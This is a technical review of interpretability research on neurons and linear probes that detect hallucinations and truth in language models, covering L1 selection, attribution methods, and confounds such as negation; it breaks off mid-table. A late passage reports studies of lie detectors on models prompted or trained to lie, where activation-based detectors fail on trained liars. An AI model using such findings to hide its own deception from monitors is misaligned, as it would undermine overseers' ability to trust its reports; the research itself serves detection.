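In total, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a partner correlated above 0.7. A few neurons are on the lists for two datasets, so there are 17 different ones. An L1 penalty tends to keep only some of the neurons that carry the same signal, so the unselected partners might have worked just as well.

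But a highly correlated partner may not be a substitute. The noise-cancelling neurons n1 and n2 from the earlier example have a correlation of 4/(√5 × 2), or about 0.89, yet n2 cannot replace n1. A direct test is to replace each selected neuron with its partner, retrain the classifier, and compare accuracy on held-out examples. Cavus and colleagues also do not report how many randomly chosen neurons have a partner with a correlation above 0.7. If nearly all of them do, 19 out of 22 is unremarkable.

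A neuron can also pass this check without being special. In the Gemma replication, neuron 4288 in layer 20 had the largest weight. *Neuron 4288*, an appendix to that project, reports that the neuron's strongest correlation was only 0.49, too low to raise a warning, but other tests showed that its high rank depended on the penalty.

### Overlap between bootstrap samples

Jaccard overlaps are easier to judge as counts. For TriviaQA, an overlap of 0.47 means that two lists of ten neurons share about six. For BioASQ, an overlap of 0.69 means that two lists of eight share six or seven, and for NQ-Open, two lists of four share two or three. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one, so the selection is far from arbitrary. Still, about four of the ten neurons on the TriviaQA list would change with another draw of the same examples.

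A bootstrap sample contains about 63% of the original examples, some of them several times, and any two samples have about 40% of the originals in common. Part of the agreement between the neuron lists therefore comes from shared training data, and new questions would probably change the list more than resampling does.

Even rerunning the procedure can change the results. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) retrained similar classifiers with different random seeds on five models and got an average overlap of 0.47. Cavus and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.628 for their NQ-Open classifier in one table and 0.702 in another, and attribute such differences to variation between runs.

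Stability selection repeats the fit on many random subsamples and keeps only the neurons selected in a large share of the fits. The resulting list should not depend on a few examples, although it may still be specific to one dataset. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) used stability selection to find neurons associated with errors in invented references, such as wrong authors or titles. They combined it with an elastic net so that correlated neurons could be selected together.

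### L1 against L2

Only one of the ten TriviaQA neurons was also in the L2 classifier's top ten. The overlap was two out of eight for BioASQ and zero out of four for NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues treat this low overlap as a typical sign of correlated neurons.

That explanation is plausible, but the check would flag almost any selection. In Fan and colleagues' comparison, the L2 ranking also agreed poorly with every other method. Very short lists make low overlap even more likely, because a neuron ranked twelfth under L2 counts the same as one ranked last. Reporting the L2 rank of every selected neuron would be more informative than counting how many appear on the L2 list.

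Changing the strength of the L1 penalty is a cleaner test because it keeps the type of penalty the same. The Gemma replication did this for neuron 4288.

| C | Rank of neuron 4288 | Neurons with positive weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | not selected | not given | 69.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 38 | 76.5% |
| 3 | 5 | 219 | 80.5% |
| 10 | 11 | not given | not given |

At C = 1, zeroing this neuron reduced the classifier's accuracy by only 1.0 point, and its own AUROC was 0.590, compared with 0.703 for neuron 833 in layer 13. Yet its weight was 1.65 times that of the runner-up, which would have made it an obvious candidate for closer study. The table also shows that the count of 38 neurons depends on the penalty, not just on Gemma. A weaker penalty gives a more accurate classifier with nearly six times as many neurons.

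### Intervention against random neurons

Cavus and colleagues measured how many of 500 questions each model answered correctly, averaged over five random seeds. The figures for random neurons presumably come from suppressing those neurons.

| Condition | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons suppressed | 0.472 | 0.477 |
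| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons | 0.482 | 0.504 |

They interpret this as confirming that the neurons have a larger causal effect than random ones. The figures do not support this well, for three reasons.

Suppressing the neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 0.496 to 0.472. If the neurons promote wrong answers, suppressing them should have raised accuracy, or at least not lowered it. Doubling their activations also lowered accuracy in both models, and we would expect drops in both directions from disturbing a network that works best as it is. The original hypothesis could still be right. Suppressing the neurons might make the model refuse more often, and this study counts refusals as errors. The sets may also include neurons with negative weights, and suppressing those could plausibly do harm. Counting correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately,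 and scaling only the neurons with positive weights, would settle this.

The comparison with random neurons is also less favourable than the conclusion suggests. On TriviaQA, suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, more than half the 2.4-point drop from suppressing the selected ones. In MedGemma, suppressing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, a larger change than the 0.9-point drop from suppressing the selected ones.

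McNemar's test compares two conditions on the same questions, using only the questions whose outcome changes. If an intervention has no real effect, a change from right to wrong should be as likely as one from wrong to right. Cavus and colleagues used the test to compare each model with and without suppression and got p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma. These results support the claim that suppression has an effect, but they don't compare suppressing the selected neurons with suppressing random ones.

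The p-values may be too small as well. A drop of 0.9 points is four or five questions out of 500. If five answers changed, all from right to wrong, the two-sided p-value would be 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 0.06, and changes in the other direction would raise it. The reported 0.026 probably comes from pooling the five seeds. If all seeds used the same 500 questions, the pooled results are not independent, which makes the p-value too small.

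A better test compares whole sets of neurons. It suppresses the selected set and many random sets, records the change in accuracy for each, and ranks the selected set's effect among the random ones. If the selected set has a larger effect than all K random sets, the p-value is 1/(K + 1), so reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random sets. The random sets should match the selected neurons in average CETT as well as in layer. Otherwise, a typical random neuron may be nearly inactive, so suppressing it would change almost nothing, and the selected set would have a larger effect simply because its neurons are more active.

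Other studies of neurons chosen by similar methods disagree about whether selected neurons have more effect than random ones. Chen and colleagues report that suppressing their selected neurons made references more accurate, while ablating random neurons did not. Vankadaru and colleagues found almost no difference between selected and random neurons in medical models. Cavus and colleagues did not check whether their interventions damage the model's general abilities. They call this test the most important follow-up.

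### Overlap across datasets and models

Cavus and colleagues found that the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists for Gemma shared four neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 0.29. The TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists shared one, and the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none, so no neuron appeared on all three.

They tested each overlap against random draws from all 348,160 neurons. Random lists of ten and eight neurons would share 10 × 8 / 348,160 neurons on average, or about 0.0002, and the chance of sharing four or more is about 2 in 10¹⁷. This test is easy to pass, since even the single neuron that TriviaQA and NQ-Open share is significant, at p = 0.0001. Some neurons are so active or so variable that a sparse classifier might choose them for many tasks. Repeating the selection with an unrelated label, such as whether the answer is long or short, would show whether those lists overlap just as much.

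Gemma's list for TriviaQA and MedGemma's list for BioASQ share three neurons, although both the model and the questions differ. One of them, neuron 4146 in layer 16, is also on Gemma's BioASQ list. Because MedGemma comes from the same family and has the same layout, a neuron's number can refer to the same unit in both models. Cavus and colleagues suggest studying neuron 4146 further. Its repeated selection is a reason to do so, but it is not yet evidence of a special role, because they did not ablate the neuron alone.

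### Good detection without a unique location

Classifiers can transfer between datasets even when their neurons do not overlap. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists have no neuron in common, but the classifier trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, and the one trained on BioASQ reached 0.646 on NQ-Open. The TriviaQA classifier scored 0.721 on NQ-Open, slightly better than the classifier trained there. So different neurons carry some of the same information about wrong answers, at least for factual questions. (Across six more varied domains, Vaddi and Vaddi found much weaker transfer.)

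Transfer can also fail in ways that are not visible in AUROC. The classifier trained on BioASQ had the best score on its own questions, 0.969, but a balanced accuracy of 0.50 on the other two sets. It still ranked the answers in those sets slightly better than chance, but its cut-off no longer separated them. Perhaps it had learned something specific to biomedical questions, such as how the model declines to answer them.

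A detector only needs to be accurate on new questions of the kind it will face, even if other neurons would have worked equally well. It can achieve this even when the selected neurons change with every training sample. A claim about where the information is located needs evidence that other neurons cannot replace the selected ones. The most direct test, which Gurnee and colleagues suggested, is to remove the selected neurons and search again. If the new set is nearly as accurate, it is better to study the larger group that includes both sets. If accuracy falls sharply, the selected neurons carry information that the classifier cannot get from the remaining ones.

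Cavus and colleagues propose, but did not run, an intervention control that draws neurons from those highly correlated with the selected ones instead of from the whole layer. If suppressing these correlated neurons changes the model's answers as much as suppressing the selected ones does, the effect comes from the correlated group as a whole, even if the L1 classifier selected only a few neurons.

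## Tracing a single decision back to neurons

The rankings so far describe what a classifier relies on across many statements. To find out why it labelled one statement false, a researcher needs each neuron's contribution to that statement's score. In a linear classifier, neuron j contributes w_j(x_j − mean_j). A classifier with hidden layers has no single weight w_j for each neuron, so researchers use other methods, which can give completely different results for the same decision.

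### A truth classifier with hidden layers

Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, the main historical example, passes the 4,096 residual-stream coordinates of one layer through three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 ReLU units, followed by a sigmoid. Each coordinate has 256 weights leading into the first hidden layer, and the whole network has about 1.09 million. Which of these weights affect the output depends on the statement, because a ReLU unit outputs zero when its input is negative.

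For any one statement, though, the network has a local weight for each input. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices of the hidden layers, and let u be the weights of the output unit. For each hidden layer k, let D_k be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. The local weight of input j is the j-th entry of

uᵀD₃W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁.

This is the gradient of the classifier's score. It stays the same under small changes to the activations, but jumps when a hidden unit switches on or off.

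Azaria and Mitchell trained the network on five topics and tested it on the sixth. Its accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA-2-7b at layer 16, where it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. For OPT-6.7b, they also shuffled the training labels, which lowered training accuracy from 86.4% to 62.5%, and concluded that the network can't fully memorise its training set. But a network with a million weights could probably memorise about 5,000 sentences if it trained for more than five passes through the data, so this result may only reflect the short training.

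Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced the LLaMA-2-7b result almost exactly, at 82.8%. They then trained and tested the same network on TriviaQA answers that the models had written themselves. The best average accuracy at any layer was 59%, so tracing this classifier's decisions would mostly explain guesses. Part of the drop may come from how they chose the questions. They kept only those that a model answered correctly in about half of ten attempts, so each question supplied both right and wrong answers, and the classifier couldn't succeed just by recognising hard questions.

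*LUMOS* (2026) still uses the method, answering multiple-choice questions by scoring every option and choosing the one with the highest score. Other researchers train linear classifiers for the same purpose, and *Truth is Universal* (2024) reviews their evidence that language models represent truth linearly. If a linear classifier is about as accurate, it is the better choice for tracing decisions, because each neuron's contribution is easy to compute and doesn't depend on the choice of attribution method.

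### Five ways to assign credit

Let f(x) be the classifier's score before the sigmoid. The probability is a poor target because the sigmoid flattens. At a probability of 0.999, for example, raising the score by 1 raises the probability by only 0.0006. Most methods also need a baseline b, a set of activations that stands for the neurons being "absent", such as all zeros.

- Gradient times input multiplies each activation by its local weight, x_j × ∂f/∂x_j. With a baseline other than zero, x_j − b_j replaces x_j.
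- Integrated gradients moves all the activations from b to x in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by x_j − b_j. (*Truth Neurons* applied this method to the language model's own answer instead of a classifier's score.)
- Shapley values come from game theory. Starting from the baseline, switch the neurons to their actual activations one at a time, and record how much f changes when neuron j switches. The Shapley value is the average of this change over all possible orders.
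- Removal sets one neuron to its baseline value, leaves the others alone, and measures how much f falls.
- Permutation importance shuffles one neuron's activations among the statements of a test set and measures how much accuracy falls. It needs labels and gives one number for the whole test set, so it cannot explain a single decision.

In a linear classifier, the first four methods all give w_j(x_j − b_j). They come apart once the classifier has hidden units. For example, take

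f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

at the point (1, 1), with baseline (0, 0). The score is 1 at the point and 0 at the baseline. Both local weights at (1, 1) are 1, so gradient times input gives each neuron 1. For integrated gradients, the path runs through the points (t, t) as t goes from 0 to 1. The gradient is 0 for the first half of the path, where x₁ + x₂ is below 1, and 1 for the second half, so each neuron gets 0.5. For the Shapley values, whichever neuron switches first changes nothing and the second raises the score by 1, so each again averages 0.5. Removing either neuron lowers the score from 1 to 0, so removal gives each neuron 1.

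Integrated gradients and Shapley values give attributions that always add up to f(x) − f(b), which is 1 here. The attributions from the other two methods add up to 2, because both neurons are necessary and each gets credit for the whole score.

Now let f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂), with the same point and baseline. Either neuron alone is enough for a score of 1, so removing one doesn't change the score, and the removal method assigns both neurons an importance of 0.

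| Method | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | max(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 and 1 | depends on how the software breaks ties |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 and 0.5 | depends on how the software breaks ties |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Removal | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |

Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 breaks the tie, and both gradient methods then give all the credit to the first neuron and none to the second, although the two are almost interchangeable. The Shapley values barely change, at 0.51 and 0.50.

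Redundancy can therefore make important neurons look unimportant when they are removed one at a time. If a hundred neurons carry the same signal and the classifier needs only one of them, each gets a score of zero. Shapley values do better, but they split the credit a hundred ways, much as an L2 penalty splits the weight. Removing correlated neurons as a group avoids both problems. In the two-neuron example, removing both lowers the score by 1.

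For a small classifier, computing time is rarely a reason to choose a worse method, because the language model needs to run only once. Integrated gradients takes perhaps 50 gradient computations per statement. Exact Shapley values are infeasible to compute, since 4,096 inputs have 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ subsets, but estimating them from 100 random orders of the inputs takes only about 410,000 runs of the classifier, which a graphics processor can do in seconds. These estimates are noisy, so the ranking of neurons with similar values is unreliable.

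### The choice of baseline

Every method that uses a baseline explains a difference, f(x) − f(b), so changing the baseline b changes what the method explains. With a baseline of zero, a neuron that is equally active on every statement can receive a large share of the attribution. For example, a neuron with a massive activation of 2,500 and a weight of 0.01 adds 25 to the score of every statement, true or false. If the baseline is the neuron's mean activation instead, the neuron typically adds or subtracts 1.4.

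The mean is usually a better baseline, and it reduces the disagreement between methods. In the first example, suppose each neuron's mean is 0.5. The baseline (0.5, 0.5) still has a score of 0, but all four methods now give each neuron 0.5, because the path from this baseline to (1, 1) never crosses the region where the classifier's score is flat.

A matched statement makes a more precise comparison. Using "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34" as the baseline for "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" removes everything the two sentences share, including the subject and the template. The remaining difference includes the effect of truth, but also the effect of having "1" in place of "34". Averaging over several false numbers reduces the influence of any one of them, but it cannot remove what is specific to the token "1".

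### Correlated inputs

Changing one neuron without changing the others can produce combinations of activations that never occur. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are both 1 on every true statement and both 0 on every false one, and that the classifier answers "true" when max(x₁, x₂) is 1. Shuffling x₁ doesn't affect the true statements, because x₂ is still 1. But half of the false statements now have x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the classifier gets them wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 75%, which gives x₁ a permutation importance of 25 points, even though its importance measured by removal was zero.

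The drop comes entirely from the combination (1, 0), which does not appear in the classifier's training data. A classifier that used only x₂ would be just as accurate on real statements and would lose no accuracy from the shuffle. Permutation importance correctly measures how this classifier behaves, but some of that behaviour is irrelevant to real inputs.

One remedy is to replace the removed neuron's value with one predicted from the other neurons, which keeps the combinations realistic. But a neuron can then get credit even if the classifier ignores it. Suppose f = x₁ and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Knowing x₂ is enough to predict the score perfectly, so Shapley values computed this way give each neuron half the credit. These values reflect both how well a neuron predicts the score and how much the classifier relies on it. To find out what the classifier depends on, it is better to set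 removed neurons to a fixed baseline, even though some of the resulting inputs will be unrealistic.

### From single decisions to a ranking

Averaging each neuron's contributions over many statements gives a ranking, but positive and negative contributions can cancel. Suppose a neuron adds 2 to the score of every true statement and subtracts 2 from the score of every false one. Its average contribution on a balanced test set is 0, even though it separates the two classes perfectly. In a linear classifier with the mean activation as the baseline, the average is exactly 0 for every neuron.

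A neuron that adds 2 to the classifier's score on true statements and subtracts 2 on false ones has an average absolute contribution of 2, but so does a neuron that adds or subtracts 2 at random. Flipping the sign of the contributions on false statements before averaging distinguishes them, because the first neuron's average is then 2 and the second's is near 0. The absolute average measures how strongly a neuron moves the score, and the flipped average measures how much it moves the score in the right direction. A neuron with a large absolute average and a negative flipped average is a likely source of the classifier's errors.

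A network with hidden layers also starts from random weights, so two training runs can reach the same accuracy while relying on different inputs. Azaria and Mitchell trained each classifier three times and averaged the accuracies. Anyone ranking neurons should compare the rankings from several runs too.

### Contributions from earlier layers

A classifier that reads the residual stream has coordinates as its inputs, and these are awkward units to rank. If the classifier is linear, its score can be divided among feed-forward neurons instead. The stream at a given token is the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and everything that earlier layers added to it, so

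w · h = w · embedding + w · (attention outputs) + Σ_j a_j(w · v_j),

where the last sum covers the feed-forward neurons of all earlier layers at that token. Neuron j adds a_j(w · v_j), its activation times the alignment of its output vector with the classifier's weights. With an activation of 3 and an alignment of 0.2, it adds 0.6. (Any constant terms go into the embedding part.)

These contributions don't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the stream rotates w and v_j together and leaves w · v_j unchanged. They also split the gap between the average scores of true and false statements into shares for each neuron and the other parts of the sum. Neuron j's share is the difference between its average activations on true and false statements, multiplied by w · v_j.

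The formula is exact only if the classifier reads the stream as it is. Many models normalise the stream before each layer, dividing it by its root mean square (RMS), and a classifier may read the normalised version. Suppose one neuron adds (3, 0) to an otherwise empty stream, another adds (0, 4), and the classifier's weights are (1, 0). The RMS is √((9 + 16)/2) = 3.54, so the score is 3/3.54 = 0.85. If we hold the RMS fixed, the second neuron contributes nothing to the score, but removing it lowers the RMS to 2.12 and raises the score to 1.41. Models that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the stream have the same problem.

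Indirect paths are usually a bigger omission. A neuron in layer 5 might detect that a city and a country don't match and write this in a direction at right angles to w. A neuron in layer 12 might then read that signal and write along w. The formula gives all the credit to the neuron in layer 12, although removing the one in layer 5 would erase the signal. The formula also leaves out neurons at earlier tokens, whose outputs reach the final token through attention. In a sentence about Paris, much of the relevant computation may happen at the token "Paris".

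### DePass

*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) follows contributions through these indirect paths. It splits the residual stream into parts that add up to the original, such as one per input token or one per neuron. It then runs the remaining layers on every part while holding attention scores, normalisation factors and neuron activations at their original values. With these fixed, attention and normalisation act on each part separately.

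A feed-forward neuron's output is harder to divide, because its activation depends on all the parts together. DePass divides it by a softmax rule that gives part m a share proportional to exp(u · h_m), where u is the neuron's input vector and h_m is the part. The shares add up to 1, so the parts always add up to the true hidden state, but the division can still be wrong. With only two parts, if u · h_m is 2 for one and 0 for the other, their shares are 88% and 12%, although the second part added nothing to the neuron's input. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is heuristic and defend it by its results. On factual questions, masking the top tenth of the input tokens changed the probability of the correct answer by 81% with the softmax rule and 59% with a linear split.

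The DePass truthfulness experiment traces a classifier's score to input tokens, not neurons. The researchers trained a logistic regression at each layer to distinguish truthful from untruthful prompts, then put a false sentence before each test question. An earlier method, TACS, removes the tokens whose own hidden states the classifier scores as untruthful. DePass removes the same number of input tokens, choosing those that contributed most to those untruthful scores. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in four of the twelve comparisons.

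| Model and questions | No added sentence | False sentence | TACS | DePass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat, CounterFact | 57.5 | 10.2 | 25.7 | 43.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CounterFact | 60.6 | 3.3 | 16.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 83.6 | 70.3 | 71.5 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 77.2 | 47.3 | 68.4 | 64.9 |

DePass did better than TACS in ten of the twelve comparisons. Both exceptions involved Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. DePass never raised accuracy above its level without the false sentence, so it seems to undo the damage from that sentence without making the model more truthful in general. The experiment lacked a condition that removed random tokens, which would have shown how much of the recovery comes from simply breaking up the false sentence.

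Hong and colleagues also ranked neurons, but by their contribution to the model's answer. In Llama-2-7b-chat, zeroing the neurons ranked highest by their decomposition method, DePass, lowered accuracy more than zeroing those with the largest activations or the largest activation times gradient. DePass could also trace a truth classifier's score to neurons if each part were measured along w instead of along the answer's output vector. The results on model answers are a reason to try this, but they don't show whether it would work for a classifier.

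### Tracing the circuit behind a truth classifier

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) traces a truth classifier's score back through the whole network. Its units are features from a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to rebuild the outputs of the feed-forward layers from sparse features. Each feature can write to several later layers. An attribution graph links the features by how much each one contributes to the next, again with attention and normalisation held fixed.

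The classifier used the difference between the mean activations of true and false statements at the last token. The statements came from Marks and Tegmark's datasets and covered cities, Spanish translations and other facts. In Gemma-2-2B, Palit and colleagues studied layer 14, where the score of true statements rose most steeply. They traced the uncorrected direction, but the 88.2% accuracy they report at that layer is for a version corrected by the inverse covariance.

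For each of 50 prompts, they built two graphs, one for the classifier's score and one for the model's most likely next token. They then ablated the features that appeared only in the classifier graph, only in the next-token graph, or in both.

| Ablated features | Approximate number | Classifier's score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 41.87 | 0% |
| Only in the classifier's graph | 168 | 29.84 | 25% |
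| Only in the next-token graph | 297 | 41.84 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 190 | 2.93 | 67% |

Ablating the shared features cut the score by 93% and "flipped" 67% of outputs, meaning that the model's most likely next token changed. A flip does not mean that the classifier's verdict changed from true to false, or that the model began to say false things. For example, after a complete statement such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", a change from a line break to the start of a new sentence would count as a flip.

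The 93% drop also needs careful interpretation, because Palit and colleagues place the cut-off between true and false halfway between the average scores of the two classes, a point that need not be near zero. If false statements averaged 30, for example, a score of 2.93 would be far outside the range of ordinary statements of either kind. The drop shows that the shared features supply most of the score, but part of that score may be the same for true and false statements.

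The results suggest that the truth score and the next token depend on many of the same features. For toxicity, ablating the features found only in the classifier's graph cut the score by 60% and changed no next tokens. For truthfulness, the same ablation cut the score by 29% and changed a quarter of next tokens. Palit and colleagues suggest that checking facts relies partly on the machinery that generates text. A comparison with random features of similar activity would make this interpretation more convincing. The ablation of next-token features is a weak control because those features were absent from the classifier's graph due to their small contribution to its score.

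The evidence on truthfulness comes from this one model. In Llama-3.2-1B, the classifier's accuracy at the chosen layer was only 55.2%, its score started at 0.11, and no ablation changed that score by more than 0.03.

The features that best predicted the truth score in Gemma-2-2B are also hard to interpret as detectors of truth. One responds to place names. Palit and colleagues describe another as a detector of factual claims in the style of news reports, but elsewhere they describe it as a feature for city names. A third responds to French proper names and French text. A feature for place names cannot by itself distinguish a true sentence about a city from a false one, so its contribution to the score may reflect the sentence's subject rather than its truth.

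## Testing whether top neurons follow truth or something correlated with it

A neuron that responds to familiarity, or to anything else that correlates with truth in a dataset, can rank high, keep its rank when the data are resampled, and predict the labels of new statements from the same dataset. To detect such a neuron, a researcher needs examples in which truth and the correlate do not match, such as familiar false statements.

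### Seven correlates

The table lists the correlates most likely to produce a misleading rank, with data that separate each one from truth.

| Correlate | Data that separate it from truth | Result expected from a neuron that follows truth |
|---|---|---|
| Text probability | Probable and improbable text that makes no factual claim | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Topic | Equally many true and false statements on each topic, with some topics held out | More active on true statements within every topic |
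| Negation | Every statement together with its negation | More active on true statements of both kinds |
| Answer format | The same questions in free-form and multiple-choice versions | Same direction in both formats |
| Length | True and false statements matched for length | Separation as good as before matching |
| Familiarity of the entity | A true and a false statement about each entity, famous or obscure | Separation within each pair |
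| The model's confidence | Confident wrong answers and hesitant right ones | More active on the right answers |

(The last column assumes a neuron that is more active on true statements. For one that is more active on false statements, everything is reversed.)

Scoring a neuron on new data has to use its direction from the training data, meaning whether higher activation indicated true or false statements there. Folded AUROC, which counts 0.1 as 0.9, would give a perfect score to a neuron that reverses completely on the new data.

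Some of these tests are unfair if the model hasn't learned the relevant facts. For example, no neuron can separate true from false statements about an obscure village if the model has learned nothing about it. Weak separation on obscure entities is therefore expected, but a reversal would be a warning sign.

### Negation

Suppose a neuron is active when a city and a country belong together, whether or not the sentence contains "not".

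| Statement | Label | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | false | 0 |
| Paris is not in France | false | 1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | true | 0 |

The neuron's AUROC is 1 on the affirmative statements and 0 on the negated ones. The four statements together form four pairs of one true and one false statement. The true statement has the higher activation in one pair and the lower in another. The other two pairs are ties, which count as half each. The pooled AUROC is (1 + 0 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.5.

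A test set with only a small share of negated statements is not enough to expose such a neuron. If a fraction q of both the true and the false statements are affirmative, the neuron's AUROC over all statements is q² + q(1 − q) = q. It would score 0.9 on a test set that is 90% affirmative, so affirmative and negated statements need separate scores.

Truth classifiers have failed in roughly this way. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifier for LLaMA 30b. They trained it on other topics, where nearly all statements were affirmative, and tested it on scientific facts. At the last layer, it got 82.6% of the affirmative facts right but only 40.8% of the negated ones, and accuracy on negated facts was 37.3% at two slightly earlier layers. A classifier that had learned only whether the parts of a sentence belong together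 would have got about 17% of the negated facts right (100% minus 82.6%), so this one had probably learned a mixture of that and truth.

Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on negated facts to only 53–60%. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had probably learned a feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not much outside it.

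*Truth is Universal* explains the failure with two directions in the residual stream. For a single coordinate j, the model it fits is

a_j = m_j + g_j t + k_j tp,

where t is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones, and m_j is the coordinate's average on that dataset. The numbers g_j together form the general truth direction, and the numbers k_j form the polarity-sensitive direction. At layer 12 of LLaMA-3-8B, on topics left out of the fit, the general direction had an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. The same two directions appeared in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 families.

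The same formula applies to the activation of a feed-forward neuron j. Its average activation on true statements minus its average on false ones is 2(g_j + k_j) for affirmative statements and 2(g_j − k_j) for negated ones. For example, neuron A could have g = 0.2 and k = 1, and neuron B could have g = 0.8 and k = 0.

| Neuron | Difference on affirmative statements | Difference on negated statements | Difference on an equal mix |
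|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | −1.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Ranking neurons by difference of means puts A first on affirmative statements but B far ahead on a balanced mix. Balancing the data therefore fixes this ranking, but it doesn't fully fix a ranking by classifier weights. A third neuron with g = 0 and k = 1 has an AUROC of 0.5 on balanced data, but subtracting it from A leaves 0.2t, so a linear classifier may give it a large weight because it cancels the noise in A.

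The severity of the problem depends on the language model and the layer. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements of the forms "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" separated along opposite directions in LLaMA-2-13B but along a common one in LLaMA-2-70B. Within the 13B model, statements about cities and their negations separated in opposite directions in early layers, at right angles in middle layers, and in roughly the same direction in later layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that the language model matters more than the classifier. It trains classifiers on affirmative statements and tests them on the negations, in models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-70B, and counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful generalisation. That threshold is low for a neuron, since one with g only slightly larger than k would meet it.

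### Text probability

Negated statements also help distinguish truth from text probability. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although that makes the sentence false. Marks and Tegmark found that the correlation between a statement's truth and the log-probability the model assigns to it was 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish translations, so a neuron that follows probability would appear to follow truth on either set. For the negated versions, the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89.

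But a neuron that reverses on negated statements could be following probability or the association between a city and its country. Marks and Tegmark's other control helps distinguish these. It consists of 10,000 texts that make no factual claim and end in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely, according to LLaMA-13B.

| What the neuron follows | Affirmative statements | Negated statements | Likely and unlikely endings |
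|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | high AUROC | high | about 0.5 |
| Text probability | high | low | high |
| Association between the two names | high | low | probably about 0.5 |

Marks and Tegmark trained classifiers on the likely and unlikely endings. These classifiers did well on Spanish translations, where truth and probability nearly coincide, but did worse than guessing on some sets where the two are negatively correlated. Marks and Tegmark concluded that the models represent information about truth beyond plausibility. Their result applies to whole directions, so neurons would still need to be tested individually. They also acknowledged that their simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

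### Confidence and role-play

A neuron that follows the model's confidence will detect many wrong answers, because models are often less sure when they are wrong, but it will miss confident errors. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) argues that such errors are a normal result of learning. A model that generalises picks up correlations in its training data and then gives confident answers about facts it never saw. Stronger correlations make these errors more confident and harder to detect.

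A confident error is still an imperfect test, since the model may have no information that the answer is wrong. It is better to use falsehoods that the model produces despite knowing the answer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) builds such a set in three steps:

1. Ask the model each question five times in its ordinary role as a helpful assistant.
2. Keep the questions on which it consistently gives the correct answer, and call that answer its default belief.
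3. Have the model play a persona that contradicts the facts, and label each response by whether it agrees with the default belief.

A neuron that follows truth should still separate the two kinds of response, unlike one that follows the content or confidence of the model's current claim.

Testing on prompted lies could still be too easy, because the prompt itself asks for falsehoods and a neuron might respond to the request. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie and on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believe. Cooney verified the trained models' hidden beliefs in their written reasoning. On prompted lies, all four detectors did better on more capable models. On the trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a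 balanced accuracy of 0.82, which Cooney attributes partly to having verified the beliefs in that same reasoning. These results are a reason not to rely on prompted lies alone, although none of the detectors was a ranked list of neurons.

### Task format in RAGTruth

Something correlated with truth can also account for most of a detector's apparent success. *RAGTruth* (2024) is a large corpus of responses that language models wrote from supplied material, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated words. It covers question answering, summarisation, and data-to-text writing (turning structured data into prose).

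Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found that hallucination rates differed greatly between tasks. For LLaMA-2-7B, 86% of data-to-text responses contained a hallucination, compared with 52% of answers and 46% of summaries. They got an AUROC of 0.712 with a rule that used only the task, flagging every data-to-text response and no others.

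This score follows from the error rates. If each task had the same number of responses, the rule would flag 47% of the responses that contain hallucinations and 12% of those that don't. Its AUROC would be (0.47 + 0.88)/2, or about 0.67.

The table compares the rule with three detectors. ReDeEP is a published detector that uses attention scores and the changes made by feed-forward layers. The logistic regression takes the residual stream as input.

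| Detector | All tasks | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summaries |
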